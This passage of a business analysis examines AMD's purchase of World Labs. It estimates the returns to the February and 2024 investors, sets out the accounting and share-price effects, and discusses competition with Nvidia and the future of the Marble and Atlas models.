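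The price is evidence against the idea that AMD was rescuing World Labs. A startup in trouble usually sells for less than its last valuation, but AMD paid well above the $5 billion valuation that press reports gave for the February round.

### What February's investors may have made

An investor's return is the sale price divided by the post-money valuation at which they bought, if they owned ordinary shares and the company issued no more shares afterwards. The table shows this return for each of the three possible meanings of the reported $5 billion.

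| Post-money valuation in February | Return | Value of the $1 billion | Value of Autodesk's $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 1.64 times | $1.64 billion | $328 million |
| $5.5 billion | 1.49 times | $1.49 billion | $298 million |
| $6 billion ($5 billion pre-money) | 1.37 times | $1.37 billion | $273 million |

A gain of 37% to 64% in about nine months is very good by most standards, but AMD's own shares gained more. They rose from about $200 at the end of February to the rough deal price of $547, or 2.7 times as much. By this measure, an investor who bought $200 million of AMD shares at the end of February would have held about $547 million, without the risk of backing a young company.

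Those who invested in 2024 made much more. If they bought at a post-money valuation of $1 billion, the sale returned about 6.6 to 6.8 times their money after dilution from the February round. The actual return is probably somewhat lower, because reports put the 2024 valuation at more than $1 billion and World Labs took money from Cisco between the two rounds.

#### What the multiples leave out

World Labs may have issued more shares after February, for example to new employees or to the owners of SceniX. If the number of shares grew by 5%, the return of 1.64 would fall to 1.56 and the return of 1.37 to 1.30.

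Any right to be repaid first, called a liquidation preference, could matter even more. In the common version, investors choose between their original investment and their percentage of the sale price. Even the lowest estimate values the February investors' percentage at $1.37 billion, more than the $1 billion they invested, so they would have chosen the percentage and the common version wouldn't change the table.

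A rarer version, called a participating preference, gives investors their money back and a share of what remains. Suppose February's investors owned 20% of World Labs and only they had this right. They would first get back their $1 billion, then take 20% of the remaining $7.2 billion, for a total of $2.44 billion. That is $800 million more than 20% of the whole price, and the difference would come out of the shares of the founders, employees and earlier investors. World Labs hasn't published its terms, which may have differed between the parts of the round.

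AMD already owned part of World Labs, which also complicates the calculation. If it owned 5%, for example, and the $8.2 billion was the value of the whole company, its stake was worth $410 million and it had to pay the other owners $7.79 billion. If the $8.2 billion was the amount paid to the other owners, the whole company was worth about $8.6 billion and everyone's return was about 5% higher. AMD hasn't disclosed how much it had invested.

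The investors received AMD shares, so their returns depend on AMD's share price. Every $10 change in that price changes the value of the 14,978,322 shares by about $150 million. An investor whose return was 1.37 times their investment at the price used in the deal would roughly break even if AMD's shares fell 27% below that price. Sellers in such deals sometimes have to wait before they can sell their new shares, which would expose them to this risk for longer.

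#### Company accounts and Nvidia's stake

The companies' accounts could provide real figures to replace some of these estimates, but their latest quarters ended before the deal closed on 13 November. AMD's ended in late September, two days before it announced the deal, Nvidia's in late October and Autodesk's on 31 October. The first quarterly accounts to cover the exchange of shares are due in early 2027.

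AMD's annual report should show what it paid and how it divided the price between World Labs' technology and goodwill, the part of a price that accountants can't assign to a particular asset. American accounting rules require a buyer to revalue any stake it already held and report the gain. If AMD had invested $50 million in February at a $5 billion post-money valuation, for example, it would report a gain of about $32 million.

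Based on the $547 price, Autodesk probably received roughly 500,000 to 600,000 AMD shares, or about 0.03% of AMD. Even a large gain on those shares would make little difference to a company of Autodesk's size.

Deutscher wrote that Nvidia was about to make a significant return but gave no figure. AMD paid only in shares, so Nvidia presumably now owns part of its main rival in AI chips, unless it sold its stake in World Labs before the deal closed. World Labs also lists Intel, AMD's oldest competitor, among its backers, so AMD may have issued shares to both companies.

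Nvidia hasn't announced what it did with its stake. It discloses its holdings in listed companies after each quarter, and the disclosure for the end of December is due by mid-February. Any AMD shares Nvidia still owns should appear there.

### The price and the competition with Nvidia

Favourable reactions focused on AMD's competition with Nvidia. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) presented the deal as a new part of that contest. Singal (2026) was more restrained in *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack* and expected the deal to narrow Nvidia's lead "a little".

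That cautious view seems right. The Straits Times calls AMD "a distant second" in chips for training and running AI models, and a team of 70 can't by itself overcome Nvidia's lead in software. But the purchase gives AMD a well-known model of its own to show customers.

Deutscher thought the purchase was a good fit for robotics. Many robots use the customisable chips that AMD acquired with Xilinx, and AMD recently introduced the Ryzen AI Embedded X100, a line of heat-resistant chips for robots. A developer could train a robot in a World Labs simulation on AMD's data-centre chips and run the trained policy on an AMD chip inside the robot. AMD is catching up with Nvidia, which already offers a similar combination with Cosmos, Isaac Sim and its own robot chips.

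The price is hard to justify from sales alone. World Labs hasn't published its revenue, but even at 20 times annual revenue, a high price for most software companies, $8.2 billion would require revenue of $410 million a year. To earn that from Marble at $1.20 per world, World Labs would have to sell about 340 million worlds a year. Subscriptions and business contracts would reduce that number, but AMD was evidently paying mostly for the researchers and their possible future work.

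Paying for researchers can still make sense for a company of AMD's size. If World Labs' advice helped AMD sell an extra $2 billion of chips a year at a 50% gross margin, AMD would earn back the price in about eight years. It would take far longer if the best researchers left. AMD may have made part of the researchers' pay conditional on staying, which is common in such deals, but it hasn't published the terms.

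Hinchliffe welcomed the deal for a different reason, as a rare one between two women at the top of the AI industry. The week before, AMD had become the first company with a female chief executive to pass $1 trillion in market value. Hinchliffe hoped the deal pointed to an industry in which a small group of men would no longer make all the decisions.

### Researchers at a chipmaker

As an independent company, World Labs could choose its research according to what its customers and investors wanted. It now also has to help AMD sell chips. These goals agree when AMD needs a demanding world model to test new hardware, but they could conflict if the most useful research needs very little computing power. A method that made Atlas run on a cheap laptop would please film-makers and designers more than a company that sells data-centre chips. (AMD also makes laptop processors, so it would have some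 reason to support such work.)

The purchase also left one fewer independent company working on world models. It was part of a wider trend of chipmakers buying AI companies. Nvidia had recently agreed to buy Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models, for about $13 billion. Customers may hesitate to depend on a chipmaker's tools if they prefer a rival's chips.

AMD has promised that the World Labs team will keep doing fundamental research, and World Labs describes the combined group as a "frontier research organization". Li's direct access to Su should help her defend that work, but she also has a broader job now. In December, *Fei-Fei Li is settling into AMD* (Hinchliffe, 2026) described her as helping Su turn the chipmaker into an AI platform company that sells models and software as well as hardware.

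The outcome therefore depends heavily on Li, Johnson and Mildenhall. Lassner, the fourth founder, had already announced his departure. If Li spends most of her time on AMD's wider strategy, Johnson and Mildenhall will have to run much of the research.

### Marble and Atlas after the sale

World Labs kept releasing products while it waited for the deal to close, and opened Atlas to the public a day before becoming part of AMD. It plans to use Atlas in future versions of Marble, which suggests that Marble will continue for some time.

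The sale announcements promised continued research but did not commit to keeping any particular product. If AMD closed the service, customers such as Preview, whose film-making tool depends on World Labs' interface, could keep the worlds they had already exported as splats or meshes but would need another supplier for new ones.

AMD's main customers are also very different from Marble's. AMD earns most of its money from data centres and wants to offer their owners everything they need to start quickly, including models. A cloud company might want to offer Atlas to thousands of its own customers, while an animator using Marble wants a good background the same day. AMD could serve both, but data centres will bring in far more money, so AMD may make the improvements they need first.

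### Open models

World Labs said it and AMD would build an open AI ecosystem with "widely accessible open models". But in the Bloomberg interview, Su said there would be both open and proprietary models and that AMD would probably expand its contribution.

AMD often uses "open" to describe a system in which customers can combine products from different suppliers. When applied to a model, the word usually means that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, though the licence may forbid commercial use. A model can be "widely accessible" through a paid website without being open in this sense.

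As an independent company, World Labs needed to charge for its models. AMD can profit from giving them away when free models lead developers to buy more of its chips, as Nvidia can with Cosmos, which it releases openly. The purchase therefore makes it more plausible that World Labs will keep its promise to release Atlas's code and trained model in early 2027.

The release's usefulness will depend on what it includes. Developers who need splats would want both Atlas-3D and the basic model, but World Labs could release only one of them without breaking its promise.

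### Will the models run well on Nvidia's chips?

Most of World Labs' customers don't have to care which chips the company uses. Marble and Atlas run on the company's own servers, and the finished splats or meshes work in ordinary graphics software. Someone with an Nvidia graphics card can still open a Marble world, and a robot developer can load one into Nvidia's Isaac Sim.

The question matters when developers can download Atlas and run it themselves. AI developers usually write models in general programming frameworks that work on both companies' chips, but a model runs fastest on the type of chip that engineers have tuned it for. AMD will naturally pay engineers to tune models for its own chips.

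AMD has little reason to make Atlas fail on Nvidia's chips, because that would exclude most potential users. It has more reason to leave the Nvidia version slower. If Atlas produced 15 frames per second on an AMD chip and 10 on an Nvidia chip of the same price, film-makers who wanted to explore scenes in real time would have a reason to switch to AMD.

Neither AMD nor World Labs has publicly committed to a level of speed for Atlas on Nvidia's hardware. If the licence allows changes, outside developers could write the missing optimisations, and Nvidia's own engineers might do so if Atlas became popular enough. Tests of the released model on AMD and Nvidia chips would show the difference in speed.
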